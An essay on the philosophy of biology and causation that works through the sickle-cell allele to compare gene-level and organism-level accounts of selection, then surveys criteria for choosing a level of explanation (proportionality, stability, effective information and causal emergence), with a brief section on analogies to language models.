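Biologists who describe natural selection as acting on genes and those who describe it as acting on organisms usually agree about which animals survive and which genes become more common. They disagree about what explains these facts. The gene behind sickle-cell disease is a standard example in this debate because it is simple enough to work out both explanations in full.

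### The gene's-eye view

The biologists George Williams and Richard Dawkins argued that we should explain adaptations by what they do for genes, mainly because copies of a gene can survive for thousands of generations. A deer's particular combination of genes disappears when she dies, since each of her young gets half its genes from its father. Over many generations, a gene becomes common if its effects tend to produce more copies of it, whether or not they help the animal that carries it.

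Thinking about genes explains facts that are puzzling if we think only about organisms. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, but her sting protects relatives that carry copies of her genes. The geneticists Richard Lewontin and Leslie Dunn studied the t-allele, a version of a gene found in house mice. Males with two copies are sterile. But when a male has one copy, well over 80 per cent of his sperm carry it, rather than the expected 50 per cent, and this helps the t-allele persist even though it harms mice.

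Dawkins compared genes to rowers whom a coach keeps moving between boats. A crew wins or loses as a whole, but over many races the better rowers turn up more often in winning boats. Similarly, an animal lives or dies as a whole, but over many generations the genes that tend to make successful animals become more common.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) traces Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors to Dawkins's distinction between "replicators" and the "vehicles" that house them. The DNA in a chicken's egg is a replicator. The chicken doesn't copy itself as a whole, so it isn't a replicator, but it is an interactor because it deals with its environment as a single whole. Hull avoided the word "vehicle" because a gene can also be an interactor. The t-allele, for example, is both a replicator and an interactor because it competes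 directly with the other allele for a place in the sperm.

The encyclopedia entry separates four questions about "units of selection": what gets copied, what interacts with the environment, what benefits in the long run, and what has the adaptations. The argument that genes last is mainly about what benefits in the long run, so organisms can still be the interactors. In *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd (2005) points out that Williams himself accepted this. He wrote in 1992 that interactors range from molecules to ecosystems, although he still called genes the units of selection.

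On this reading, gene-level and organism-level explanations don't compete, because they answer different questions. A conflict begins when someone claims that genes are always the interactors too.

### The sickle-cell calculation

Everyone has two copies of a gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The normal version, or allele, of this gene is labelled A here, and the sickle-cell allele S. People with two S alleles (SS) have sickle-cell disease. People with one of each (AS) are mostly healthy and have some protection against malaria, which people with two normal alleles (AA) lack.

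Suppose that in a place with a lot of malaria, the three combinations, or genotypes, have these fitnesses, meaning relative chances of surviving to have children: 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS. These numbers are only illustrative. Let $q$ be the proportion of alleles in the population that are S, and suppose that people choose partners without regard to this gene. A copy of S then has a probability of $q$ of being paired with another S and $1-q$ of being paired with an A. The same goes for a copy of A. The average fitnesses of the two alleles are

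$$
\begin{aligned}
w_S &= (1-q)(1) + q(0.2) = 1 - 0.8q,\\
w_A &= (1-q)(0.9) + q(1) = 0.9 + 0.1q.
\end{aligned}
$$

They are equal when $1 - 0.8q = 0.9 + 0.1q$, which gives $q = 1/9$, and both are then about 0.911. The proportion of S in the next generation is

$$q' = \frac{q\,w_S}{q\,w_S + (1-q)\,w_A},$$

a version of the replicator equation that moves forward one generation at a time.

| S alleles now | Average fitness of S | Average fitness of A | S alleles in the next generation |
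|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.992 | 0.901 | 1.1% |
| 11.1% | 0.911 | 0.911 | 11.1% |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.93 | 25.9% |

When the sickle-cell allele, S, is rare, nearly every copy is paired with the normal allele, A, in someone protected from malaria. As S becomes more common, more copies are paired with another S, in someone with sickle-cell disease. S therefore spreads when it makes up less than a ninth of the alleles and declines when it makes up more.

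### The bookkeeping objection

Some biologists argued that since we can always describe selection by giving each allele a fitness, the simplest view is that all selection is for or against single genes. Sober and Lewontin (1982) reply in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* that these fitness values can describe the result of selection without describing its cause.

The table shows why. The fitness of S falls from 0.992 to 0.76 as S becomes more common, although people with each genotype are as likely to survive as before. The allele fitnesses are averages of the genotype fitnesses, and they change only because the proportions of the genotypes change. We also can't work backwards from these averages to the genotype fitnesses. If we knew only that both alleles had a fitness of 0.911, we couldn't tell whether S protected anyone from malaria.

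The objection is easiest to see at the stable frequency, where about 7,901 of every 10,000 newborns are AA, 1,975 are AS and 123 are SS. If the fitnesses are actual chances of survival, about 790 of the AA children and 99 of the SS children die, but none of the AS children do. Each allele loses 8.9 per cent of its copies, so A and S have the same fitness. Someone who looked only at the allele fitnesses might conclude that selection had stopped, when it is killing almost 900 children in every 10,000.

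Sober's theory that a positive cause never makes its effect less likely supports the same conclusion. Replacing an A with an S raises a person's chance of surviving from 0.9 to 1 if the other allele is A, but lowers it from 1 to 0.2 if the other allele is S. So S is neither a positive nor a negative cause of survival. Dawkins's rowing comparison fails here for the same reason. S is like a rower who improves a crew unless it already includes someone like him, so his average over many races reflects his partners more than his rowing.

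The objection applies only when an allele's effect depends on the allele it is paired with. If the fitnesses were 1 for AA, 0.9 for AS and 0.8 for SS, each copy of S would lower its carrier's fitness by 0.1 whatever the other allele was, and we could reasonably say that selection acts against S. Sober and Lewontin therefore allow that selection can act on single genes, but they reject the inference that it must do so whenever we can calculate a fitness for each gene.

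### Other alleles as the environment

In "The Return of the Gene" (1988), Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher reply that we should treat the other allele as part of a gene's environment. Among copies paired with an S, A has a fitness of 1 and S has 0.2, while among copies paired with an A, S has a fitness of 1 and A has 0.9. Each allele then has a constant fitness in each environment, and its overall fitness changes only because the environments become more or less common.

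A good reply to the charge that an allele's effect is inconsistent is that the effects of genotypes also vary from place to place. Without malaria, AA people would survive about as well as AS people, but nobody concludes that the AS genotype isn't a cause of survival where there is malaria. It is hard to see why an allele should be disqualified as a cause because its effect depends on a neighbouring allele, if a genotype isn't disqualified because its effect depends on mosquitoes. If a cause had to have the same kind of effect against every background, biology would have very few causes. The philosopher Kenneth Waters rejected Sober's requirement.

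Sterelny and Kitcher conclude that there are often several equally good ways to represent a case of selection, one of which always treats genes as the causes. Both have defended higher-level explanations elsewhere, Kitcher for Mendel's rule and Sterelny for adaptations. These positions are consistent, because a gene-level account can always be available without always being the most informative one. Lloyd still considers their view reductionist, because they guarantee an account of every case only at the level of genes.

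Sober replied in "The Poverty of Pluralism" (1990) that Sterelny and Kitcher had misunderstood the biological question. Suppose a trait harms the animals that have it but helps their groups survive. Biologists want to know whether the trait spread because of competition between groups. We could assign fitnesses to genes either way, so being able to do so doesn't answer the question. Sterelny, Kitcher and Waters responded that asking for the real unit of selection is "an exercise in muddled metaphysics".

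### Whether the gene-level model depends on the higher level

Lloyd argues that gene-level models aren't real alternatives, because biologists have to build them from higher-level ones. To say how well allele A does when paired with S, we need the fitness of people with the AS genotype. Waters accepts that both models use the same number but thinks it means something different in each. In one it describes the prospects of a gene in a certain genetic environment, and in the other the prospects of a pair of genes. Lloyd considers this a change of labels. She adds that when Peter Godfrey-Smith and Lewontin derived a model based on alleles from one based on genotypes, the new model still included the fitness of a genotype.

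Her best example is the t-allele. Lewontin and Dunn found that it was rarer than they expected from its advantage in sperm, even after they allowed for the sterile males. House mice breed in small groups, and sometimes every male in a group has two copies of the t-allele. The females then cannot have young, so the group dies out and its t-alleles are lost. The full explanation involves competition in the sperm, differences in fertility between mice and the extinction of groups.

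Waters can translate all this into facts about genes by dividing an allele's environment according to the allele it is paired with, the sex of the mouse and the make-up of the group. But Lloyd asks how anyone would know to include the group without first studying what happens to groups. Lloyd, Dunn and colleagues (2005), in *Pluralism without Genic Causes?*, add that Williams advised biologists not to look for higher-level effects unless a gene-level account had failed, and that most followed his advice. Methods for detecting such effects came from biologists who took groups seriously.

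This history is a good reason to look for effects at several levels, but we can't use it to identify the causes, just as we can't tell whether a virus causes a disease from which medical specialty discovered it.

Lloyd's other argument, which she credits to Lewontin, is more general: allele frequencies alone don't determine what happens next. Suppose that 10 per cent of alleles are S. If people choose partners at random, 10 per cent of S copies are paired with another S. The average fitnesses are then 0.92 for S and 0.91 for A, so S becomes more common. But suppose many people have children with relatives, so that 30 per cent of S copies are paired with another S. The averages are then 0.76 for S and about 0.91 for A, so S becomes rarer. The allele frequencies and genotype fitnesses are the same in both populations, but the alleles are paired differently. To predict the next generation, we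 therefore also need to know how common each genotype is.

A defender of the gene-level model can answer that this is just information about how often each allele occurs in each environment. That is true, but the model then contains everything that the genotype model does. Genotype models also need information about alleles, because we can't work out the next generation's genotypes without knowing which allele each parent passes on. Lloyd accepts that models based only on genotypes are incomplete for this reason. Her argument therefore shows that a good model needs information from both levels. It doesn't show that genotypes are the real causes and alleles are not, and she and her co-authors say she never held that view.

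### Drawing the line in a different place

In *Why Genic and Multilevel Selection Theories Are Here to Stay*, Waters (2005) argues that the models divide up the same causes differently, whereas he had earlier said that they describe different causes. In the genotype model, both alleles are part of what is selected, and malaria is part of the environment. In the gene-level model, one allele is selected, and the other is part of the environment along with malaria. On this view, there is no single correct place to draw the line, and we should choose whichever division is most useful.

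Waters also applies Woodward's intervention test. If we could swap one allele in an embryo, we would change both the child's genotype and the child's chance of surviving. Because the same intervention changes the allele and the genotype, the test gives us no reason to place the cause at the higher level rather than the lower one.

Lloyd and colleagues reply that if both models describe the same causal structure, little is left of Waters's pluralism. They doubt that two ways of dividing up the same information give us different explanations. They also say that Waters now admits that practical considerations favour the models with several levels.

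By this stage, the two sides agree on what happens to people with each genotype, what would happen if we changed an allele, and how common S will become. Their remaining disagreement about sickle-cell disease is mostly over which description to prefer.

Much of the confusion comes from treating two gene-level accounts as one. The first gives each allele a single average fitness and treats it as the cause of the allele's success or failure. Sober and Lewontin are right to reject this account, because the average can change even when no genotype's chance of survival does. The second, Sterelny and Kitcher's, describes the effect each allele has when paired with each possible partner. It avoids the objection, but only by including the facts about pairs of alleles that the genotype model describes.

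### Facts and conventions

Other cases involve a disagreement about facts. Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson distinguish multiple ways of representing one process from multiple kinds of process in nature. They think the choice between equivalent models is a matter of convention, but whether group selection played a part in a trait's evolution is a matter of fact.

Two herds of ten deer illustrate the difference. One herd has eight fast deer and the other has two. In either herd, a fast deer leaves two young and a slow deer leaves one, and the young are as fast or slow as their mothers. The proportion of fast deer across the two herds rises from a half to two-thirds.

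The Price equation, a common tool for studying selection, splits this change into a part due to differences between herds and a part due to differences within them:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(W, Z) + \overline{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}.$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a fast deer and 0 for a slow one, $w$ is the number of young she leaves, and $Z$ and $W$ are the averages of these for each herd. The first term measures how closely a herd's success goes with its share of fast deer, and the second measures the same connection among the deer within each herd. The left side is the average number of young, 1.5, times the change in the proportion of fast deer, 1/6. The result is

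$$0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16.$$

We set up the example so that a deer's herd makes no difference to her. The faster herd does better only because it contains more fast deer, even though this result seems to show that selection between herds accounts for 36 per cent of the change.

A different method, contextual analysis, tests whether a deer's herd affects how many young she has once we account for her own speed. Here it correctly finds that the herd has no effect. The two methods give exactly the same result for how common fast deer become, but explain it differently. Unlike the dispute over A and S, this one has a correct answer, because moving a deer to the other herd would not change how many young she has.

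Contextual analysis also has problems. Suppose each herd's valley can feed exactly 15 young. A deer in the fast herd then has stronger competition and leaves fewer young than an equally fast deer in the slow herd. A biologist using the method would find selection on herds, even though both herds leave the same number of young. According to the 2012 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the philosopher Samir Okasha concluded that neither method identifies the causes correctly in every kind of case. Contextual analysis seems to work better for most cases of selection at several levels, while the Price equation may be more useful for some cases of selection among genes.

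Okasha also distinguishes the gene's-eye view, which is a perspective, from genic selection, which is a process. We can take the gene's-eye view of any evolutionary change that alters gene frequencies. Genic selection happens only when genes within the same organism compete, as when the t-allele gets into most of a male's sperm. So we can take the gene's-eye view of the sickle-cell allele, but it is not an example of genic selection. Sober and Waters both criticised parts of Okasha's position, and Okasha agreed with many of their points in *Reply to Sober and Waters* (2010).

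Philosophers still disagree about how much of the debate is about facts. Pierrick Bourrat argues that there are never two distinct levels of selection. If we compare individuals and groups in the same environment over the same period, he says, selection of groups is a by-product of selection of individuals, so the two levels are just different perspectives on one process. His argument fits the first version of the herds, where a herd's success is just the sum of what its members would have achieved anywhere. It is less convincing for the mice, because a female's chance of having young depends on which males are in her group, and adding up the young of every female doesn't remove that dependence.

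### What carries over to language models

The bookkeeping objection applies to language models trained by rewards for whole answers. We could calculate the average reward for all answers that contain the word "therefore". If those rewards were high for proofs and low for recipes, the average would rise when engineers added more mathematics problems to the training, even if the answers to each kind of question stayed the same. Like the fitness of S, the average would be accurate, but to explain why a particular proof was good, we would have to look at what the word does in that proof.

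The debate also suggests caution about inferring how a system works from the equivalence of two formulas. The allele and genotype models predict the same frequencies. Similarly, the probability a language model gives a text equals the product of the next-token probabilities, but this doesn't show that the network considers only one token at a time.

Lloyd's objection that the lower-level account borrows from the higher-level one applies to a language model only if the lower-level account leaves out the network's weights. Knowing only that the model predicts tokens one at a time isn't enough to calculate what comes next, just as knowing only the allele frequencies isn't enough. But the weights and the input are enough to calculate every token's probability, so defenders of higher-level organisation can't argue that an account that includes the weights depends on theirs.

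Language models also differ from the sickle-cell case because we often don't know the underlying process. Biologists know how the sickle-cell allele affects people, so they can argue about how to describe a process they understand. One network might compute a conclusion before it starts writing an argument, while another might reach the same conclusion only as it writes, and the two networks' probabilities could match for every token. Which process a network uses is a fact about that network, so we can't settle it by choosing a convenient description.

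## Criteria for choosing a level

Biologists can agree on how the sickle-cell allele spreads and still disagree about whether to describe its spread in terms of genes or organisms. Philosophers have looked for general criteria for such choices, and they usually test them on an example from Stephen Yablo (1992). Experimenters have trained a pigeon, Sophie, to peck at targets of any shade of red and to ignore other colours. They show her a scarlet target, and she pecks. We could explain the peck by saying that the target was scarlet or that it was red. Most people prefer "red", but it is hard to find a rule that justifies this preference without also recommending explanations that nobody would want.

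### Causes and interventions

Weslake replied to the exclusion argument using a rough version of Woodward's theory of causation. In the more exact version, X causes Y in background conditions B if X has two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, such that, under B, an intervention that changed X from $x_1$ to $x_2$ would change Y.

An intervention on X must override whatever usually determines X, and it must not affect Y except through X. Smokers, for example, often have yellow fingers and often get lung cancer. Giving up smoking would change both the colour of their fingers and their risk of cancer, but it isn't an intervention on the fingers, because it affects the lungs by a separate route. Scrubbing the fingers clean would be an intervention, and it wouldn't lower the risk, so yellow fingers don't cause cancer.

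The definition is easy to satisfy, since one suitable change in one set of conditions is enough. If the experimenters had swapped the scarlet target for a blue one, Sophie wouldn't have pecked, so the target's being scarlet caused her to peck, and so did its being red. The definition rules out false causal claims, but we need another criterion to choose between true ones.

### Proportionality

Yablo answered that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to bring it about and no more. We can test this by asking what would have happened if the target had fitted one description but not a narrower one. If it had been red but not scarlet, say crimson, Sophie would still have pecked, so "scarlet" contains unnecessary detail. If it had been brightly coloured but not red, say green, she wouldn't have pecked, so "brightly coloured" contains too little detail and "red" contains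 the right amount.

Yablo concluded that the target's redness, not its being scarlet, caused the pecking. Woodward accepts both properties as causes. He thinks proportionality comes in degrees and measures how well a true causal claim explains the effect.

Woodward also restated the idea in terms of variables, which requires us to specify the alternatives. If the alternative to "scarlet" is "not scarlet", the explanation wrongly implies that a crimson target would have stopped Sophie from pecking. A variable with a separate value for every shade can describe her behaviour correctly, but many of the distinctions make no difference to whether she pecks. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" matches "pecks" and "doesn't peck" exactly. In 2010 Woodward took this kind of match as the ideal.

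Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober showed that requiring a cause to match its effect exactly asks too much. Suppose Y is 6 when X is 3 or 22, and only then. It would be strange to call "X was 3" a poor explanation of why Y was 6 just because 22 would have had the same result. Woodward then dropped the requirement. In his later version, the better explanation of a given effect is the one that shows more fully what the effect depends on, without implying any dependence that doesn't exist.

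On the later version, a full list of shades, with a rule for which ones make Sophie peck, is as good as "red". Proportionality still counts against "scarlet rather than not scarlet", but it permits us to leave out the exact shade without requiring us to.

### Stability

A causal relation is stable to the extent that it still holds when background conditions change. Sophie pecks at red targets only if there is enough light and the nerves from her eyes are intact. If she pecked at them only in one cage on weekday mornings, the relation would be much less stable.

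Stability doesn't help us choose between "scarlet" and "red", because turning off the light would make both irrelevant. It is more useful for comparing the target's colour with activity in particular cells. Suppose even a small movement of the target changes which cells in Sophie's eye respond to it. The relation between red targets and pecking would survive that movement, but the relation between one particular group of cells and pecking would not.

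Critics object that nothing is more stable than the laws of physics, so stability should always favour the lowest level. Woodward replies that his criteria are for choosing among explanations we can actually give. In the mid-1950s, for example, Richard Feynman said he didn't understand why some materials become superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. He had helped create the theory that describes the electrons in them, so in principle an explanation followed from physics he knew. But nobody could give one until John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer showed which features of the material the effect depends on.

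### Conditional irrelevance

Proportionality allows us to leave out lower-level details when they are conditionally irrelevant. This means that the details matter to the effect on their own, but make no further difference once we have fixed the higher-level variable. If X is the higher-level variable, Y the lower-level one and E the effect, then

$$P(E \mid do(X = x),\, do(Y = y)) = P(E \mid do(X = x))$$

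for every value $y$ that is compatible with $x$. The notation $do(X = x)$ means that an intervention sets X to $x$. The exact shade of Sophie's target matters on its own, because changing scarlet to cyan would stop her from pecking. But if we hold it fixed that the target is red, changing the shade makes no difference.

This is a stronger condition than multiple realisation, which requires only that different lower-level states can produce the same higher-level one. Suppose Sophie had been trained to peck at every shade of red except maroon. Scarlet, crimson and maroon would still all be ways of being red, so red would still be multiply realised. But someone who knew only that the target was red couldn't predict whether she would peck. The same problem arises with Sober's cigarettes, because smoking either kind counts as smoking, but the risk of cancer depends on the ingredient.

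To defend a higher-level explanation, we therefore have to show that the differences between the lower-level states that fit it don't matter to the effect. Showing that many such states would have fitted it isn't enough. For the baseball model, we would have to show that its answers about baseball stay the same when we vary everything except how the network represents players and teams.

Lower-level details often make almost no further difference once the higher-level variables are fixed, though perfect conditional irrelevance may be rare. At a given temperature and volume, almost every arrangement of a gas's molecules gives the same pressure. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff describe a simple computer model that reproduces the flow of real fluids while omitting most facts about their molecules. They point out that if such details always mattered, we couldn't model a bulldozer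 without modelling its quarks. Bacteria also adapt to a change in their surroundings across a wide range of protein levels.

In other cases, we can leave out only some of the details. *Autonomy generalised* extends Woodward's idea to this partial independence between levels. Facts about the brain probably help to explain behaviour even after we take someone's beliefs and desires into account, and in that case Woodward thinks an explanation that combines the two is better than a purely psychological one.

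Woodward claims that when conditional irrelevance holds, the higher-level explanation is no worse than the detailed one would be, and is usually the only one we can give. He doesn't argue that the higher-level explanation would still be better if we had both.

### Franklin-Hall's objection

Some philosophers want to show that higher-level explanations are sometimes better in their own right. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) argues that Woodward's criteria can't do this, because his theory places almost no limits on what can be a variable.

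Suppose a variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks when it is scarlet and doesn't when it is cyan, so its values perfectly match whether she pecks. By Woodward's 2010 standard, "scarlet rather than cyan" is as proportional as "red rather than not red". We can always construct a low-level variable like this by pairing exactly what happened with one specific alternative that would have changed the outcome.

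Requiring a variable to cover every way in which the effect could come about would rule out one that leaves out too many colours, but it would also make explanations too general. Suppose Sophie also pecks when someone offers her food, tickles her chin or stimulates part of her brain with electricity. The most complete variable then has the values "red target or food or tickling or stimulation" and "none of these". Franklin-Hall says that such explanations cause "a kind of explanatory hypoxia", because they are pitched at such a high level that they include almost nothing about what happened. By the same rule, we couldn't explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. We would have to say that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit flu, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens.

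Stability alone does not rule out the long list. The list depends on more background conditions than "red" does, such as light for seeing the target and air to carry the smell of food, but we can write those conditions into the cause. It then becomes "a red target with enough light and working eyes, or food with enough moving air, or ...". If we include every condition, nothing in the background can disrupt the relation. The explanation is then perfectly stable and complete, but it amounts to saying that Sophie pecked because she was in one of the situations in which she pecks.

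### Three replies

Woodward answers that we shouldn't combine things that can vary independently. A target can't be both scarlet and cyan all over, so these are two values of one variable. But the experimenters can tickle Sophie whatever colour the target is, so tickling and colour are separate variables. If they blindfolded her, the target would stop having an effect, but tickling would still work. An explanation can represent this only if it keeps the two variables separate.

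Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, starts from Woodward's theory, on which an explanation should show which interventions would have changed the outcome. "Red rather than not red" includes all the information in "scarlet rather than cyan", since any change to cyan is a change to a colour that isn't red. It also covers all the other colours, so it is strictly more informative.

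The long list doesn't improve on "red" in the same way, because it tells us that Sophie wouldn't have pecked if there had been no red target, food, tickling or stimulation, but not that changing the target's colour alone would have stopped her. For all the list tells us, she pecked because someone tickled her, and changing the target would have made no difference. Blanchard therefore prefers "red" to the list. His other example is a rock that breaks a window at 3.8 metres per second, when any speed above 3 would have broken it. "Faster than 3 metres per second" is better than the exact speed, but "a fast rock or a bomb" is worse, because there was no bomb, so preventing one wouldn't have saved the window.

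Fang and Zhang (2024) make the point about information more general by borrowing a method from machine learning. Programmers may want to know which feature of an image makes a self-driving car stop, when all they have is the value of every pixel. The method groups two images together if setting the input to either one has the same effect on the car. In symbols, two detailed states $x_1$ and $x_2$ belong together when

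$$P(Y \mid do(x_1)) = P(Y \mid do(x_2)).$$

For colours and pecking, this puts all the reds in one group and all the other colours in another. The resulting variable is the coarsest one with a definite effect, meaning that the effect of each value doesn't depend on how we bring that value about.

Fang and Zhang prove that if a coarse variable has a definite effect, so does every finer version of it that keeps at least one case from each group. Scarlet falls under red and cyan under not red, so each has the same effect as its group. The claim about red therefore implies the claim about scarlet and cyan. The reverse doesn't hold, because we can't infer what Sophie does with crimson from what she does with scarlet and cyan.

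These replies defeat the scarlet and cyan example, and Woodward and Blanchard give good reasons to reject the long list. But each reply depends on first deciding what the variables are. The machine-learning method gives "red" if we apply it to colours, but if we apply it to complete situations, including whether anyone is tickling Sophie, it groups together every situation in which she pecks, which reproduces Franklin-Hall's list.

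Woodward's test of independence helps, but it doesn't identify a single correct set of variables. Suppose we record whether the target is red and whether there is a "match", meaning that the target is red and someone is tickling Sophie, or neither. All four combinations are possible, so these variables pass the test. When Sophie pecked, the target was red and nobody was tickling her, so there was no match. If we change the target to blue and still have no match, someone must be tickling her, and she pecks anyway. According to these variables, the colour made no difference on that occasion.

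The natural response is that experimenters can change a target without touching the pigeon, while changing the target's colour and preserving the "mismatch" requires two changes. This is a good reason to reject the odd variable, but it comes from knowing how targets and pigeons work, not from the criteria. So a weaker form of Franklin-Hall's objection still holds. Once we have sensible variables, we can use the criteria to identify a level that is neither too detailed nor too abstract, but we can't use them to determine which variables are sensible.

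The replies also do not change Woodward's modest conclusion. "Red" is more informative than "scarlet rather than cyan", but not than a complete list of shades and their effects. Blanchard still finds "red" better than the complete list because it describes the same dependence more concisely.

### Whether a higher-level cause replaces a lower-level one

Christian List and Peter Menzies draw a stronger conclusion in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2008). The exclusion argument assumes that an effect with a sufficient physical cause cannot also have a higher-level cause. List and Menzies argue that whether this is true depends on the facts of each case.

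On their account, a cause has to make a difference to its effect, meaning that the effect would occur if the cause did and wouldn't occur if the cause didn't. Suppose a target that wasn't scarlet would most likely have been another shade of red. Sophie would then have pecked anyway, so the target's being red made a difference and its being scarlet didn't. They call a higher-level causal relation like this realisation-insensitive, because it would still hold if the lower-level state that realises the cause were slightly different. In such cases the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, which is the reverse of what the exclusion argument concludes. If the trainers had taught Sophie to peck only at scarlet, the relation would be sensitive to the shade, and the target's being scarlet would be the cause.

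Woodward agrees that insensitivity to lower-level details makes a higher-level explanation possible, but he doesn't think it makes the lower-level claim false. On his theory, scarlet counts as a cause of the pecking if at least one change to the colour would have stopped it, and changing scarlet to blue would have done so.

Most of this disagreement disappears if we state the alternative to the proposed cause. Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet rather than blue, but not because it was scarlet rather than crimson. List and Menzies would have to say which alternative was most likely before they could say whether "scarlet" was a cause. Woodward's view doesn't require this, and it lets us keep a true claim about the lower level while admitting that another claim explains more.

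### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to choose levels by calculation instead. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a quantity called effective information, which measures how much setting a system's present state tells us about its next state. If the system has $n$ states, we set it to each of them equally often, and then

$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{ij}\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{q_j}.$$

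Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the system goes to state $j$ after we set it to state $i$, and $q_j$ is the average of $p_{ij}$ over all starting states $i$. Terms with $p_{ij} = 0$ count as zero. The result is in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) illustrates the idea with a system of four states. Suppose the first three lead at random to one another or back to themselves, each with probability 1/3, and the fourth always stays where it is. If we set all four equally often, each is also the next state a quarter of the time, so every $q_j$ is 1/4. Each of the first three states contributes $\log_2\frac{1/3}{1/4} \approx 0.415$ bits. The fourth contributes $\log_2\frac{1}{1/4} = 2$ bits. Therefore

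$$EI \approx \frac{3(0.415) + 2}{4} \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

Merging the first three states into one gives a system with two states, each of which always leads back to itself. If we set the system to each state equally often, each contributes $\log_2\frac{1}{1/2} = 1$ bit, and the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls an increase like this causal emergence. With 999 wandering states instead of three, the detailed description has only about 0.01 bits, while the merged one still has 1.

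Merging states also has a drawback, because a system with fewer states can carry less information. A light switch has 1 bit of effective information, while a dial with 256 settings that each produce a different brightness has 8. Merging therefore raises effective information only when the gain in reliability outweighs the loss of states. Hoel compares this to error-correcting codes, which make messages reliable over a noisy line by using only some of the possible signals.

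### Different interventions at the two levels

The comparison between 0.81 and 1 has a flaw. In the detailed system, we set the first three states three-quarters of the time in total. In the merged system, we set the group they form only half the time. The two figures come from different experiments. If we use the same interventions at both levels, the difference disappears:

| How often we set each state | Four states | Two states |
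|---|---|---|
| Each of the four a quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| The group half the time, the fourth state half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

This holds beyond the example. The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that merging states can never increase the information one variable carries about another. So for any fixed set of interventions, the merged description has at most as much information as the detailed one.

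Hoel openly gives equal weight to each state in a description, and he has since defended the practice. If the weights had to match across levels, he argues, the strength of the connection between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms each contains. This is a fair reason to treat "on" and "off" equally when studying the switch. But it doesn't make the two experiments the same, so a higher figure for the merged system doesn't show that merging has revealed causal information missing from the detailed description.

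In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson interpreted Hoel and colleagues as claiming that scientific reductionism is false. Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. Either way, the four-state example doesn't refute reductionism, because we worked out everything about the merged system from the detailed one.

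Eberhardt and Lee, in *Causal Emergence* (2022), object that the higher-level variables Hoel's method selects can make interventions ambiguous. Suppose we change the example so that the third state has a 10 per cent chance of leading to the fourth, and otherwise leads equally often to the first three. Merging the first three states still raises effective information, from 0.73 bits to 0.89. But setting the system to the merged state no longer has a definite effect, because the chance of moving to the fourth state is 10 per cent if we do it by choosing the third state and zero if we choose the first or second. The machine-learning method that Fang and Zhang use would keep the third state separate. Eberhardt and Lee also show that the order in which we leave out a variable and merge states can change the result.

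### Newer versions of causal emergence

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) accepts that the theory shouldn't depend on one choice of interventions, and replaces effective information with two simpler quantities. A cause's sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause, and its necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect without the cause. For example, a room's temperature is necessary for a thermostat to read 20°C, but the exact positions of the room's molecules aren't, because many other arrangements would give the same reading.

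In the original four-state system, with each state set equally often, the average sufficiency is 1/2 and the average necessity is 5/6. Adding them and subtracting 1 gives a score of 1/3. After merging, all three values are 1. If we set the group of merged states half the time at both levels, the score is 0.6 before merging and 1 after, so the gain no longer depends on using different interventions at the two levels.

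However, merging changes the effect as well as the cause. With the detailed description we have to predict which of four states comes next, but with the merged one we only have to predict which of two does. Suppose we keep the four separate causes but ask only whether the system ends up in the fourth state. Every cause is then completely sufficient for its effect, and the score rises from 1/3 to 1/2 just because we have asked an easier question. The rest of the gain comes from necessity. The first state isn't necessary for staying in the group, because the second or third would do as well. Yablo gave much the same reason for preferring "red" to "scarlet".

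Hoel's older theory picked a single best level, but his new one divides the score among several. He merges the states of a system step by step and records how much each step adds to the score. In one eight-state system, the most detailed level contributed 0.14 of a total of 0.41, and the final merging into two groups contributed 0.18. In a similar system with more structure at the intermediate levels, the intermediate steps contributed more. Dividing the score this way is closer to explanatory pluralism, though the result still depends on the order in which we merge the states.

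Hoel also discards groupings that misrepresent how the detailed system behaves, which partly answers the complaint about ambiguity. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes a similar safeguard in later work by others, where merged states must have high effective information and also predict the detailed states to a set accuracy.

There are 15 ways to group four states, 4,140 ways to group eight and more than 50 trillion ways to group twenty, so researchers need shortcuts for large systems. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) is part of the effort to find them. *Emergence* (2025) reviews an alternative measure by Fernando Rosas and colleagues that avoids grouping states. It also reports that Brennan Klein and colleagues applied Hoel's approach to networks of interacting proteins in more than 1,800 species. They generally found more causal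 emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. A causal emergence score alone doesn't show what the higher-level groups of proteins do or which questions they help to answer.

### Putting a number on proportionality

In effective information, the effect is the system's whole next state. In *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, Gebharter and Eronen (2023) instead look for a way to measure proportionality itself, building on work by Paul Griffiths and colleagues. They assume that a generalisation explains more if it can be used to answer more questions about what would have happened in other circumstances, and they acknowledge that other views of explanation could lead to different results.

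Suppose the experimenters show Sophie eight colours equally often, four of them shades of red. We can then compare the total information in each variable with how much of that information is about whether she pecks.

| Variable | Information in the variable | Information about pecking |
|---|---|---|
| The exact colour | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Red or not red | 1 bit | 1 bit |
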